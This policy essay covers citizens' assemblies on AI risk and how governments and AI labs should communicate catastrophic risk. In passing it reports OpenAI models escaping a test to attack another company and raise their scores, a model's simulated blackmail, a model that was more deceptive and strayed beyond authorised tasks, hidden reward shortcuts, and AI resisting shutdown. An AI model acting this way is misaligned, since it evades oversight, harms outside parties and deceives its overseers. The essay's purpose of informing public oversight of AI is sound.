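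The clearest change in policy followed classroom discussions of generative AI, which Britain's Department for Education commissioned in 2025. Teachers ran the discussions with a toolkit. More than 1,000 pupils took part over six weeks, and many stressed the importance of their relationships with teachers. Davies (2026), in *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, writes that the government changed its standards for AI in schools as a result. Tim Davies works for Connected by Data, the non-profit behind the project, so he is partly judging his own organisation's work. But his account is plausible, because the department had a specific decision to make and had asked for the pupils' views.

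### Panels run by AI companies

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked roughly 1,000 Americans what principles an AI system should follow. Participants proposed principles online and voted on each other's, and Anthropic trained a model on the results. The political theorist Hélène Landemore reports in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that this model was less biased in some areas than the standard one, which followed principles written inside the company.

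The exercise had little lasting influence. According to Anthropic's documentation for its Claude 3 models, it led to one added principle, on respect for disability rights. In January 2026 the company published a new "constitution" setting out how Claude should behave. A small internal team had written it with advice from outside experts and from Claude, but not from the public. Anthropic had meanwhile spent a week using an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 Claude users about their hopes for AI, but the users did not discuss anything with each other.

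OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme, also from 2023, funded ten teams to test ways of consulting the public. Landemore, who advised the programme, complains that it fell far short of what OpenAI's reach could support.

Meta came closest to running real deliberation. In 2022, it worked with Stanford University to bring together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries in small online groups to discuss bullying in virtual reality. Two forums on generative AI followed in 2023 and 2024, each with more than 1,000 people. In one, participants from Turkey, Saudi Arabia, India, Nigeria and South Africa discussed AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* reports that participants liked the idea of agents but wanted to control them, and were less comfortable with agents acting alone if they could not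 see what the agents were doing. Participants also used AI tools more after the forum, a result that benefits the sponsor.

These exercises show that companies can quickly organise public discussion across many countries. But each company chose the question and was free to ignore the answer. Each asked how AI should behave, which assumes that the company will build it.

### Has anyone asked a panel about extinction?

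None of the panels above whose members were chosen by lot was asked directly about loss of control or extinction. The case book includes more than 80 projects, so a panel elsewhere may have been asked without attracting much notice.

The Swiss assembly could have raised loss of control itself, but none of its proposals dealt with it. In the questionnaire beforehand, 63% of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable. Preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI received 21% of all choices for national priorities, compared with 9% for preventing unemployment and supporting workers, yet work became one of the assembly's five issues. Members came closest to addressing loss of control in their preamble, where they called AI a "good servant, bad master" and asked for limits on how far AI systems can make decisions autonomously.

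This doesn't show that deliberation made members less worried about control. They were writing proposals for Swiss society and politicians, who can retrain workers but have little power over the labs building the most capable systems. The published programme also had no session on catastrophic risk.

A small panel in Britain came closer to the subject of catastrophic risk in 2023. Connected by Data organised the People's Panel on AI alongside the government's AI Safety Summit, which had loss of control on its agenda. Over four days, members of the public followed the summit's webcasts, attended fringe events and questioned experts who had been at the summit. But their task was to review the summit as a whole, and Davies reports no verdict from them on extinction.

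The AI Risk Inquiry, run by the peace organisation Project Save the World, did ask about extinction. It met weekly for five weeks from late October 2025, and members read and watched material by AI experts between meetings. Its fifteen members had registered and paid. Peace Magazine's *Deliberating About Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which prints the transcript, acknowledges that the organisers were unable to choose them by lottery. Eight members took part in the final session, including a climate scientist, an energy executive and a wildlife behaviourist.

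The members agreed that AI posed a serious risk, though some thought this depended on how people designed and used it. When the moderator, Metta Spencer, asked whether machines might escape human control and even exterminate humanity, Rose Dyson, a Canadian scholar, answered that "we should be very worried". Nitin Sonawane, an Indian engineer, wanted a way to shut AI down.

Participants disagreed about a pause. Konstantin Samoilov thought a pause would be useless because "bad guys" would carry on in secret, and Brian von Herzen did not expect Chinese companies to stop. Dyson thought the group's recommendations could not work without a pause. Peace Magazine's *Project Save the World’s “AI Risk Inquiry” Final Recommendations* (2026) calls a pause ideal but "unrealistic". The group also recommended international regulation and a global citizens' assembly on AI.

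People who pay to spend five weeks on AI risk can't represent the public. Spencer also influenced the discussion heavily. She explained at length why an AI system might resist being turned off, and she proposed the global assembly herself, while acknowledging that a moderator shouldn't make proposals. The inquiry is still useful as a rehearsal, because its members could accept that extinction was possible and still discuss practical questions, such as whether satellites could detect secret AI training from the heat of the data centres.

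### An assembly to set the pace

In June 2023, Landemore, Sorota and Tang proposed giving randomly chosen citizens a role in governing AI (*Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*). Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, returned to the idea in September 2026, eleven days after Dario Amodei called for slower development. They proposed that a citizens' assembly representing all of humanity help set the pace of frontier AI.

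Their argument starts from the race among AI companies, which takes place within a race between the United States and China. American companies and officials use the race with China as their main argument against binding rules at home, so slowing it would also weaken the excuse for the domestic race.

Landemore and Tang think each race is closer to a *stag hunt* than to a *prisoner's dilemma*, which many people assume it is. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. The stag hunt is named after a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau, in which a group of hunters can catch a stag if they all keep to their posts. If any of them leaves to catch a hare, which is a smaller but certain meal, the stag escapes. Every hunter prefers a share of the stag, and takes the hare only for fear that someone else will leave first.

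Some invented numbers show why the difference matters. They give the value to one lab of each combination of choices.

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab slows down** | 4 | 0 |
| **Lab races** | 3 | 2 |

The lab does best if it and its rival both slow down. But if it thinks its rival is only 50% likely to do so, slowing down is worth 2 on average and racing is worth 2.5, so it races. Slowing down becomes the better choice once the lab is more than two-thirds confident that its rival will slow down. Inspections that raised its confidence to 90% would therefore lead it to slow down without anyone forcing it.

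If racing ahead of a cautious rival were worth 5 instead of 3, the lab would do better to race, whatever its rival did. The game would then be a prisoner's dilemma, and reassurance would not help. Which game the labs and governments are playing depends partly on how dangerous they think AI is. Those who expect a race to end in disaster even for the winner have little reason to want the lead, but those who think the warnings are exaggerated may want it. Landemore and Tang's argument is therefore strongest for players who already believe in the danger. Donald Trump has dismissed warnings of extinction, so he may not be one of them.

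Landemore and Tang argue that reassurance requires both verification and a witness whom every side believes. They want an independent assembly because evaluators invited in by the labs could provide verification, but not every side would believe them.

This witness may not need to be a group of citizens, though. Assembly members could not see whether a lab was secretly training a larger model, so they would depend on inspectors. An international inspectorate could report to governments directly, as one does for nuclear material. Citizens have a better claim to decide what the limits should be, since everyone bears the risk.

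### The Citizens' Track at the United Nations

A separate campaign wants to give citizens' panels a regular place in international talks. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for governments and other interested groups, first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Before the meeting, Davies asked the UN for a "Citizens' Track", in which it would identify questions that need public deliberation, invite assemblies around the world to discuss them, and report back on how it had used the results. He also asked for "docking points", such as a slot on the main agenda or a chance to comment before the agenda is set, so that official talks would have to consider the assemblies' conclusions.

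Davies and three co-authors published a white paper, *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, on the day the meeting opened. They launched it at an official side event, held a workshop at the UN two days later and ran an exhibition booth. In the summary, they warn that AI governance will lack legitimacy and risk public backlash unless affected people help to shape it. They also say that public participation "cuts through geopolitical and corporate gridlock", a bold claim given how little most mini-publics have influenced governments.

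The campaign had reached the margins of the Dialogue but not its main conclusions. More than 3,000 people attended, including delegations from 163 countries. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* lists recurring themes such as unequal access to AI, human rights and international cooperation, but a citizens' track is not among them. Five civil society coalitions complained in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026) that governments and other participants had few chances to engage directly. If organisations with delegates in Geneva struggled to be heard, a citizens' panel elsewhere would find it even harder.

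The next session is in New York in May 2027. To prepare, Citizens' Track on AI held workshops in September on a toolkit for local assemblies. But catastrophic risk is not central to the campaign. The priorities it chose from the UN's list were building countries' capacity to use and govern AI, its social and economic effects, compatibility between national rules, and transparency and human oversight.

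### Could an assembly keep up, and would anyone obey it?

The Swiss assembly finished in mid-November 2025 and its final report appeared in February 2026. In September 2026 Amodei feared that AI agents might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. If a global assembly took a year to recruit its members, brief them and translate for them, it could be answering questions about models that companies had already replaced.

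Landemore has a plan for this problem, in three stages:

1. Companies use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should and should never do, which produces a draft within months.
2. People discuss the draft with each other online, with AI systems moderating.
3. Local and national assemblies feed into a global one, which can confirm, change or replace the draft.

If time runs out, there will at least be a draft. But the first stage relies on the companies whose conduct is in question, while Landemore and Tang's later proposal requires independence from them. AI systems may also distort what people tell them. Landemore cites an investigation by The Economist which found that the values of 25 leading models were often more extreme than those of the average person in the 88 countries surveyed. She accepts that the draft would have limited legitimacy and wants the UN to keep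 the companies from controlling the process.

A standing panel might be a simpler answer, because its members would not have to start from nothing each time a new model appeared. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* proposes a council of 100 Americans who would serve for two years after a three-month briefing and choose between constitutions that others had drafted for AI systems. DemocracyNext's *AI Governance* suggests that the time deliberation takes may be an advantage, because it slows decisions just enough to take account of safety. The delay would help only if companies waited for the result.

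Whoever briefs the members would have a great deal of influence. In the plan for an American council, experts from government and industry would compile the training materials. South Korea's reactor panel is a better model, because supporters and opponents each wrote a chapter of its briefing book. Even with balanced briefings, citizens could not work out whether the chance of catastrophe is nearer 5% or 50% when specialists can't agree, but they could decide what to do about the disagreement. Alexey Prokhorenko, a member of the AI Risk Inquiry, said that a risk of 2% or 5% was still too big to take. Someone who holds that view doesn't need to know which expert is right, unless the true figure is far lower than any of them thinks.

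Some of the evidence would also be secret. To judge the pace of development, an assembly would need to know what unreleased models can do. Companies guard this information, and details of how a model escaped a test could help someone repeat it. Juries sometimes hear confidential evidence, so secrecy need not rule out an assembly. But the wider public would have to accept its decision without seeing all the reasons, which strengthens Cristina Lafont's objection to deferring to panels. Evaluators could publish a summary instead, but the assembly's members would then depend on whoever wrote it.

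A global assembly is feasible, at least on a small scale. Organisers chose 100 people by lot from around the world for an assembly linked to the 2025 UN climate conference, and the members spent more than 40 hours learning about the subject. But if 100 seats matched the world's population, about 4 members would be American and 17 Chinese. That split is fair because all of humanity shares the risk, but the American government is unlikely to let such a body restrain American companies. Members from authoritarian countries might also not feel free to disagree with their governments.

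Landemore does not expect the result to be legally binding. She compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court enforces but which has gained influence over decades. A slowdown may be needed much sooner than that. She also suggests barring countries from joint research or chip supplies if they refuse to take part, but only other governments and companies could impose that penalty.

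Panels' lack of power is a more basic problem than their slowness. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that research on AI and democracy concentrates too much on randomly chosen panels and too little on the lasting groups through which citizens shape collective behaviour. A panel disbands, so unlike a union or a party, it cannot punish a politician who ignores it. National assemblies could overcome this more easily than a global one, because a parliament could promise beforehand to vote on their recommendations or write them into the conditions for releasing a model. The resulting rules would bind only companies within that country's reach, but a limit in the United States would cover several of the leading labs.

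### Which decisions suit citizens?

Xiyue trusts citizens' assemblies to judge acceptable risk but not to diagnose technical faults, and considers them well suited to reviewing whether institutions acted legitimately. Assemblies are too slow to respond to an emergency, in Xiyue's view, but they can decide beforehand what officials may do in one, so that a quick response still has public authority.

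Applied to catastrophic AI risk, this gives a workable division:

| Decision | Who should make it? |
|---|---|
| How much risk of catastrophe is acceptable, and for what benefits? | Citizens, after hearing specialists who disagree |
| On what conditions may a company go on to a more capable model? | Citizens set the aims, and specialists turn them into tests |
| Has a particular model passed the tests? | Independent evaluators |
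| Why did a model escape, and how can engineers contain it? | Specialists |
| Should someone shut a system down tonight? | Officials, within limits that citizens helped to set |
| Did the company and the officials act properly? | Citizens, using evidence from investigators |

The boundary between values and technical facts is not always clear. Evaluators who decide how many failed tests are too many also decide how much danger other people should face. Citizens would need to ask them about that choice, and the evaluators would need to explain it without using the mathematics to avoid the question.

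The attack on Hugging Face shows how the division could work. Citizens could not have traced how OpenAI's models reached the internet, and nobody should have waited for an assembly before stopping them. But OpenAI had no legal duty to disclose the attack, because the harm fell below the threshold in state law. A panel could judge whether that threshold is too high without knowing anything about network security. Once investigators established when OpenAI knew what its models had done, a panel could also judge whether the company told the public soon enough.

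## How should governments and AI companies discuss severe risks?

Researchers have tested how campaigners might warn people about AI but have done less work on how a minister or a company should. The best evidence comes from institutions that had to explain vaccines, unemployment figures, earthquakes and tornadoes.

### Finding out what people need to know

The deficit model lets experts decide what the public is missing. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed the *mental-models method* about thirty years ago to make experts find out instead. A mental model is a person's picture of how something works. Kara Morgan and Baruch Fischhoff describe five steps in Issues in Science and Technology's *Mental Models for Scientists Communicating With the Public* (2023):

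1. Ask members of the audience what they have to decide and what their options are, then ask specialists what they know that bears on the decision.
2. Draw the specialists' knowledge as an *influence diagram*. An arrow from one factor to another means that knowing the first should change a prediction of the second, as knowing someone's age changes the prediction of severe COVID-19.
3. Interview members of the audience about the topics in the diagram, with open questions that they can answer in their own words.
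4. Compare their picture with the specialists' and look for gaps in both.
5. Draft a text, ask people to say whatever comes to mind as they read it, then revise it and test it again.

The interviews nearly always produce surprises. People assumed that radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses, contaminated a home for years, like toxic waste, when the problem is fairly easy to fix. A leaflet on the physics of radon would not have corrected that mistake. In Kenya, poultry farmers rejected a disinfectant dip that could have reduced food poisoning. Experts had not known that shoppers avoided dipped carcasses because they feared the chemicals.

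Morgan and Fischhoff are advocates of the method, and a long list of its uses doesn't prove that it works better than relying on a good writer. But it is inexpensive, and it catches mistakes before the public sees them.

### Applying the method to loss of control

Suppose a government wants to help citizens decide whether to support a law requiring outside tests of the most capable AI models before release. A simple version of the specialists' diagram might contain the factors below. The last column gives invented examples of what interviewers might hear.

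| Factor | What it affects | What someone might say |
|---|---|---|
| What training rewarded | What the system tries to do | "Why would it hate us?" |
| Whether the system can recognise a test | Whether testers see its normal behaviour | "They'd have noticed in the lab." |
| Access to the internet and other computers | How much damage it can do | "It's only a chatbot." |
| Monitoring | How soon people notice | "Somebody must be watching it." |
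| Copies running elsewhere | Whether people can shut it down | "Just unplug it." |

The remark about hatred is a reasonable guess. According to the Royal Society's *Communicating AI*, notes from a 2019 workshop, the public usually imagines AI as a superhuman intelligence with a body. Someone who imagines AI this way may reject the law because killer robots seem far-fetched, although the danger doesn't require a body or hatred.

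Specialists should use the interviews to revise their own diagram too. Judging by the discussion groups on GM food, people will probably ask who pays for the damage and whether inspectors can enforce rules against the company's wishes. Both questions affect safety. For example, a company that expects to pay for damage has more reason to shut a system down early.

Loss of control is a harder subject than radon because specialists disagree about some of the arrows. They know that models can escape from a test, because it has happened, but they disagree about whether a future system could resist every attempt to stop it. The text should identify that point of disagreement. A first draft might read:

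> An AI system can do something its makers don't want without being hostile to people. Training rewards it for results, and it may get them in ways nobody intended. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a test reached the internet and attacked another company, where they found information that raised their scores. Specialists disagree about whether more capable systems could do something similar that nobody could stop. Unplugging one computer would not help if copies of the system were running on others. The proposed law would let outsiders test a model before its release, but tests can miss problems, especially if the model recognises that it is being tested.

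People thinking aloud while reading a draft might ask who the outsiders are or whether the attack hurt anyone, and the next draft should answer those questions. The text works if readers can explain why someone might support the law and why someone might oppose it. Whether readers support the law themselves is a poor measure, because a misleading text could also persuade them.

### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

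Officials often leave out uncertainty because they expect it to make them look incompetent. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people, reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020). In one, people read that Britain had an estimated 1,484,000 unemployed. Some also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and others read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". The table shows each version's pooled effects, in standard deviations, compared with giving the figure alone.

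| How the text expressed uncertainty | Trust in the number | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|
| A numerical range | −0.15 | −0.03, possibly zero |
| A sentence in words | −0.55 | −0.21 |

Giving a range reduced trust very little, while a vague sentence reduced it rather more. The pattern was similar for migration, which divides the British public. In another experiment, with 1,531 readers of the BBC News website, a range had no detectable effect on trust in the number or in the statisticians. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (2023), Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues found much the same when they tested COVID-19 figures on 10,519 people.

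These experiments dealt with facts that could in principle be counted, such as the number of people out of work. The chance of extinction can't be counted in this way, and any estimate of it would have an enormous range. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* also reviews older studies of environmental health risks, which had less favourable results. Between a quarter and a half of people took ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, but between 8% and 20% took them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. The evidence for preferring numbers to vague hedges is therefore good for official statistics but only suggestive for AI catastrophe.

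Admitting drawbacks can reduce acceptance more than admitting uncertainty does. *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines* (Petersen, Bor and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments on more than 13,000 Americans and Danes. Disclosing a vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to accept it but raised their trust in health authorities. Vague reassurance was the worst choice. It did not increase acceptance, and it lowered trust and made people more likely to believe conspiracy theories.

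One-sided persuasion sometimes works, which is why institutions are tempted by it. Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*, gave Britons either a persuasive or a balanced text about a new nuclear power plant. Readers of the persuasive text supported nuclear power more but trusted the information less. The balanced text helped most with people who were already neutral or hostile. An institution that will need the public's trust again later should probably present balanced information and accept a smaller immediate gain in support.

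The case for candour is stronger when bad news is likely to follow. *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* (Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues, 2022) asked 328 people in Britain to imagine a government announcement about a vaccine. Some were told it was 60% effective, and others that it was between 50% and 70% effective because the data did not allow a more precise figure. Both groups trusted the speaker equally. Everyone was then told that the best research put the figure nearer 40%. Trust fell in both groups, but it fell further, by about a third of a standard deviation, among those given the single figure. The sample was small and the announcement imaginary, but the result fits what happened to the Cumbrian farmers.

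Candour can also mislead people if it exaggerates the uncertainty. Until 2025 the American public health agency, the CDC, stated that there was no link between vaccines and autism, which is what the research shows. That year it changed the text to emphasise that nobody could rule out a link. The University of Copenhagen's *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (2026) describes an experiment with nearly 3,000 Americans in which the new text made vaccines seem riskier and lowered trust in the agency. Almost nothing can be ruled out completely. An AI company can use uncertainty to exaggerate the danger, by saying that nobody can rule out catastrophe, or to play it down, by saying that nobody has proved the danger.

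### The reassurance at L'Aquila

By March 2009 the people of L'Aquila, in central Italy, had felt tremors for months. *Reflections on the L'Aquila trial and the social dimensions of disaster risk* (Imperiale and Vanclay, 2019) reconstructs what happened next, using more than 1,100 pages of court documents. An amateur seismologist was making alarming predictions from radon measurements, a method that most scientists did not accept. On 30 March the regional civil protection agency announced that it foresaw no more shocks, and a magnitude 4.1 tremor struck that afternoon.

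Guido Bertolaso, head of the national Department of Civil Protection, knew that nobody could promise this, and phoned a regional councillor to complain. He also told her he was sending the country's best earthquake scientists to a meeting in the city. He said the meeting would be "more of a media move", "because we want to reassure and calm people".

The scientists met for an hour the next day. They agreed that nobody could predict earthquakes and that stronger tremors were unlikely. But Franco Barberi, who chaired the meeting, warned that a big earthquake would come sooner or later, and that the only defence was better planning and stronger buildings. Most of the public heard a different message from Bertolaso's deputy, Bernardo De Bernardinis. Before the meeting, he had told a local television station that there was no danger because the tremors were releasing energy, and that people should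 drink a glass of Montepulciano instead of worrying. Broadcasters used that interview, not the press conference held afterwards.

At 3.32 a.m. on 6 April an earthquake of magnitude 6.3 struck the city and killed 309 people. *At Fault?* (Hall, 2011) describes a resident named Vittorini, whose wife and daughter died. He had persuaded his family to stay in their flat that night, partly because he remembered the claim that each tremor made a large earthquake less likely.

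In 2012 a court sentenced six scientists and De Bernardinis to six years in prison each. Many commentators abroad thought that Italy was punishing scientists for failing to predict an earthquake. *The L'Aquila earthquake case is not "science on trial"* (Etienne and Palermo, 2012) replied that the case concerned public communication, and that Italian officials had sometimes played down dangers with few consequences for themselves. An appeal court acquitted the scientists in 2014, and Italy's highest court upheld the acquittals a year later. The judges held that the scientists had given correct advice and that only the department was responsible for what it told the public. The courts upheld De Bernardinis's conviction but reduced his sentence to two years.

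That division of responsibility may be right in criminal law, but it meant that the people best able to correct a false reassurance had no duty to do so. Outside evaluators could be in the same position. If they report that they found no sign of dangerous behaviour and the company then announces that its model is safe, the evaluators need the right to contradict the company in public.

Imperiale and Vanclay add that those at the meeting gave little attention to the city's weak buildings and lack of emergency plans, which experts had known about or could have checked. People could have acted on that information without a prediction.

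### Warnings that come to nothing

An institution that wants to avoid false reassurance will warn more often, and most of its warnings may prove false. For example, about three-quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms. Researchers disagree about how much harm these false alarms do.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that they killed more people where false alarms were more common. A one-standard-deviation increase in the share of false alarms raised expected deaths by 12% to 29%. For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues interviewed people within a month of real warnings. People were less likely to protect themselves where the local false-alarm rate was higher, although the rate did not predict how common they thought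 false alarms were. But *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), which surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States, found no link between the local rate and protective action, and people who thought false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter.

The deaths are the most important outcome, but they are only indirect evidence of how people reacted. In the surveys, people described their reactions directly, though they may not have remembered or reported them accurately. Trainor and colleagues also found that people mean different things by "false alarm". Someone who saw a tornado miss the town may well think the warning was right. It would be rash to assume that false alarms do no harm.

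Explaining the basis for a warning seems to help people respond well. Victoria University of Wellington's *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems* (2026) concludes that false alarms generally do not stop people from responding, as long as they understand the basis for the warning. In an experiment reported in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), people decided whether to salt a town's roads on cold nights. Telling them the probability of freezing significantly improved their decisions, but slightly reducing the number of false alarms did not.

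People who warn of extinction can build a track record only by forecasting smaller events, because nobody would be left to credit them if the warning came true, and it will look like a false alarm if it doesn't. If AI agents still can't take over the internet in September 2027, when Dario Amodei's forecast runs out, many people will think he raised a false alarm, even if the danger was real. He could reduce this problem by publishing a probability and the signs he expects to see first, then reporting next year how the forecast turned out.

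### Turning a survey into a public statement

The best-known figures on AI catastrophe come from a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. It asked them to estimate the likelihood of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". According to Kestin and Soares, 1,321 researchers answered this version of the question, and their median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%.

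The two figures differ because some researchers gave very high answers. Suppose ten people answer 0, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, 10, 15, 40 and 80%. The median, or middle value, is 5%, but the average is 16.2% because the two highest answers make up about three-quarters of the total. Quoting only the average makes a typical researcher sound more worried than they are, but the median alone hides the worried minority.

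Here are two misleading ways to report the survey:

- **"Scientists say there is a one in six chance that AI will wipe us out."** This uses only the average and presents it as a shared finding. It also omits disempowerment, in which people might survive but permanently lose control of their future.
- **"Experts are 95% sure that AI is safe."** The question covered only the very worst outcomes, so someone could answer 5% and still expect AI to cause wars or mass unemployment. Nobody would call an aircraft safe if it had a 5% chance of crashing.

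Real headlines have made similar mistakes. *Responsible science communication can be a catalyst for trust in technology* criticises the popular claim that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of extinction from a failure to control AI, because it was based on answers from only 162 people. The criticism of the sample was fair, but the median was again 10% when 661 researchers answered a similar question about loss of control in the 2023 survey.

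That result exposes another problem. Loss of control is only one way in which AI could cause a catastrophe, so it cannot be more likely than a catastrophe from AI of any kind. Yet the narrower question got the higher median. Different researchers answered the two questions, but the likeliest explanation is that mentioning loss of control brought it to mind. The numbers are rough opinions, and a public statement should make that plain:

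In late 2023, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. The question set no deadline, and the median answer was 5%. Some much higher answers raised the average to 16%. Another version of the question produced a higher median. Most invited researchers did not reply, and AI has advanced a great deal since then. These figures are opinions, and nobody knows how to calculate the true risk.

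Several prominent researchers have given higher estimates since, but for different outcomes and periods:

| Who and when | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, December 2024 | Human extinction | 30 years | 10% to 20% |
| Dario Amodei, September 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | Not stated | 25% |
| Evan Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | 10 years | Over 10% |

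Averaging these figures or treating them as an update of the survey would be wrong. People who volunteer a figure are not a representative sample, and other leading researchers, such as Yann LeCun, have dismissed the danger. A government that wants to know whether opinion has shifted should pay for a new survey with exactly the same question.

### What governments and companies publish now

The International AI Safety Report is the closest thing to an official scientific assessment of these risks. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, leads it with experts from many countries. The February 2026 edition judged that AI systems could not yet permanently escape human control, but were improving at some of the skills they would need to do so. This judgement is carefully worded, but it dates quickly. The attack on Hugging Face five months later did not disprove it, since the damage was limited.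 But a minister who quoted it in August without giving its date would have offered false reassurance.

Governments' risk registers are less informative about AI. Britain's National Risk Register rates the likelihood and impact of emergencies such as floods and pandemics. In 2025 the government put AI in a separate analysis of long-term risks, without such ratings. That is defensible, because nobody could justify a precise score for the risk of losing control of AI. But the government could publish what it would do in such an emergency and who would be in charge.

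Frontier labs publish *system cards*, which describe how they tested a new model and what they found. Labs can be frank in them. In its May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic disclosed the simulated blackmail attempt and explained that testers had designed the scenario to leave the model few other options. But the company chooses which results to include, and the cards, while useful to specialists, are too long and technical to inform other readers well.

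In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, and the Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. To judge the decision, outsiders need to know which tests the model failed, by how much, and what OpenAI changed before it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

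Google gave more detail about a mistake of its own in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, published in October. During training, a penalty meant to discourage a model from taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to its written reasoning too. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

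This is close to a good disclosure, because it explains the error, measures the effect and draws a lesson. The error was also fairly easy for Google to disclose, since it supported the company's existing policy of not penalising what models write in their reasoning. Disclosing a failure that made the company look reckless would be a harder test of its candour.

### Advice for governments

A government should start by telling people what it is doing about the risk, which official is responsible, and what remains undone. Nobody seems to have tested this approach for AI, but people in the GM discussion groups asked for exactly this information, and the L'Aquila meeting provided little of it.

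Warnings should include something people can do. Research on fear appeals supports this fairly strongly, though mostly for health risks. Households have no remedy for a loss of control over AI, but citizens can respond to a consultation or question a candidate, and businesses can restrict what their AI agents have access to. Governments should admit that these are small contributions.

Ministers should also say in advance how they will respond to a danger. They could announce, for example, that if independent testers find that a model can copy itself out of a secure network, the regulator will block its release until the developer fixes the problem. A public rule lets people see whether the government keeps its word, and makes it harder for ministers to play down a danger when acting on it becomes inconvenient. The evidence comes from a few cases, such as the South Korean reactor panel and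 the Finnish veto, so it is suggestive at best.

Scientific advisers need to be free to speak without a minister's approval. The L'Aquila and BSE cases both support this, as do the surveys of whom people trust. The two cases can't prove that independent advisers would have prevented either disaster, but the reform takes little money or effort.

Finally, governments need permanent staff who know how to test a message. According to Morgan and Fischhoff, the US Food and Drug Administration began to build this expertise in 2003 but later disbanded its support staff, and its advisory committee on risk communication has not met since 2018. They think the agency might have communicated better during the pandemic if it had kept this expertise, which is plausible but unproven.

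### Advice for AI companies

Because companies profit from the systems they describe, their statements need more outside checking.

| What a lab should do | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Report incidents quickly, including what it does not yet know | Vaccine experiments on candour and on later bad news | Moderate, but indirect |
| Give numbers, dates and test conditions instead of calling a model "safe" | Experiments on official statistics | Good for statistics, weak for AI |
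| Let outside evaluators publish without the company's approval | L'Aquila, and surveys of whom people trust | Moderate |
| State in advance which results would stop a release | Cases of kept and broken promises | Weak, but consistent |
| Keep warnings apart from product launches | Research on speakers' motives | Weak |

A first incident report can be short. It should state what happened, who was affected, whether it is still going on, and when the next report will come. Waiting for a complete explanation gives other people time to announce the incident first, as Hugging Face did in July.

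A promise to stop development is worth making only if the company means to keep it. People who remember that Anthropic withdrew its pledge to halt development will trust its next pledge less. A condition for stopping would be more believable if an outside body could check it and a contract or law enforced it.

### Secrets, panic and rivals

The public needs to know that a model broke out of a test, what it did and whether it could happen again. It rarely needs details that would help attackers, such as exactly how the model escaped. Security researchers already handle this problem by telling a software company about a flaw privately and publishing the details later, often after 90 days, so the company has time to fix it. A recipe for a biological weapon can't be fixed this way, so it should stay secret indefinitely. Since a company can also use secrecy to hide embarrassing failures, a regulator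 with access to the full evidence should decide what to withhold.

Fear of panic is a worse reason for silence. It led officials to reassure the public at L'Aquila and over BSE, and both ended badly. Sociologists have studied behaviour in disasters since the 1950s and found that mass panic is rare. People mostly look for information and help those around them. An AI emergency could be different. If a government announced that an AI system had got into the banks' computers, it would be sensible for each customer to withdraw money, but disastrous if everyone did. Customers would probably find out even if the government said nothing, so this is a reason to prepare instructions and guarantees beforehand and publish them with the warning, rather than to withhold it.

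Extreme fear can make people consider safety at an early stage, according to the Royal Society workshop notes, which draw this benefit from earlier discussions of climate change, nuclear power and GM. This is only an observation from workshops, and it does not justify exaggerating the risks.

The objection about rivals is the most serious for companies. A lab that reports ten failures can look more dangerous than a competitor that had twenty and reported none, and the vaccine experiments suggest that candour can reduce support for a product. Requiring every lab to report on the same terms would remove much of that disadvantage. Aviation offers a partial model. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports of mistakes from American pilots and others, and published the lessons without their names. People can be honest because NASA does not regulate them. With only a handful of frontier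 labs, readers could often guess which one had made a report, so AI companies would need legal protection as well as anonymity.

Rules in one country would not bind foreign labs, and a detailed report of a failure might show those labs how to build a more capable system. A regulator could receive the full report and publish only the failure and its consequences. Foreign labs would still learn a little, but some of that knowledge would be useful for safety. For example, if one lab discovers that a common training method makes models hide what they are doing, everyone is safer when its rivals stop using that method.
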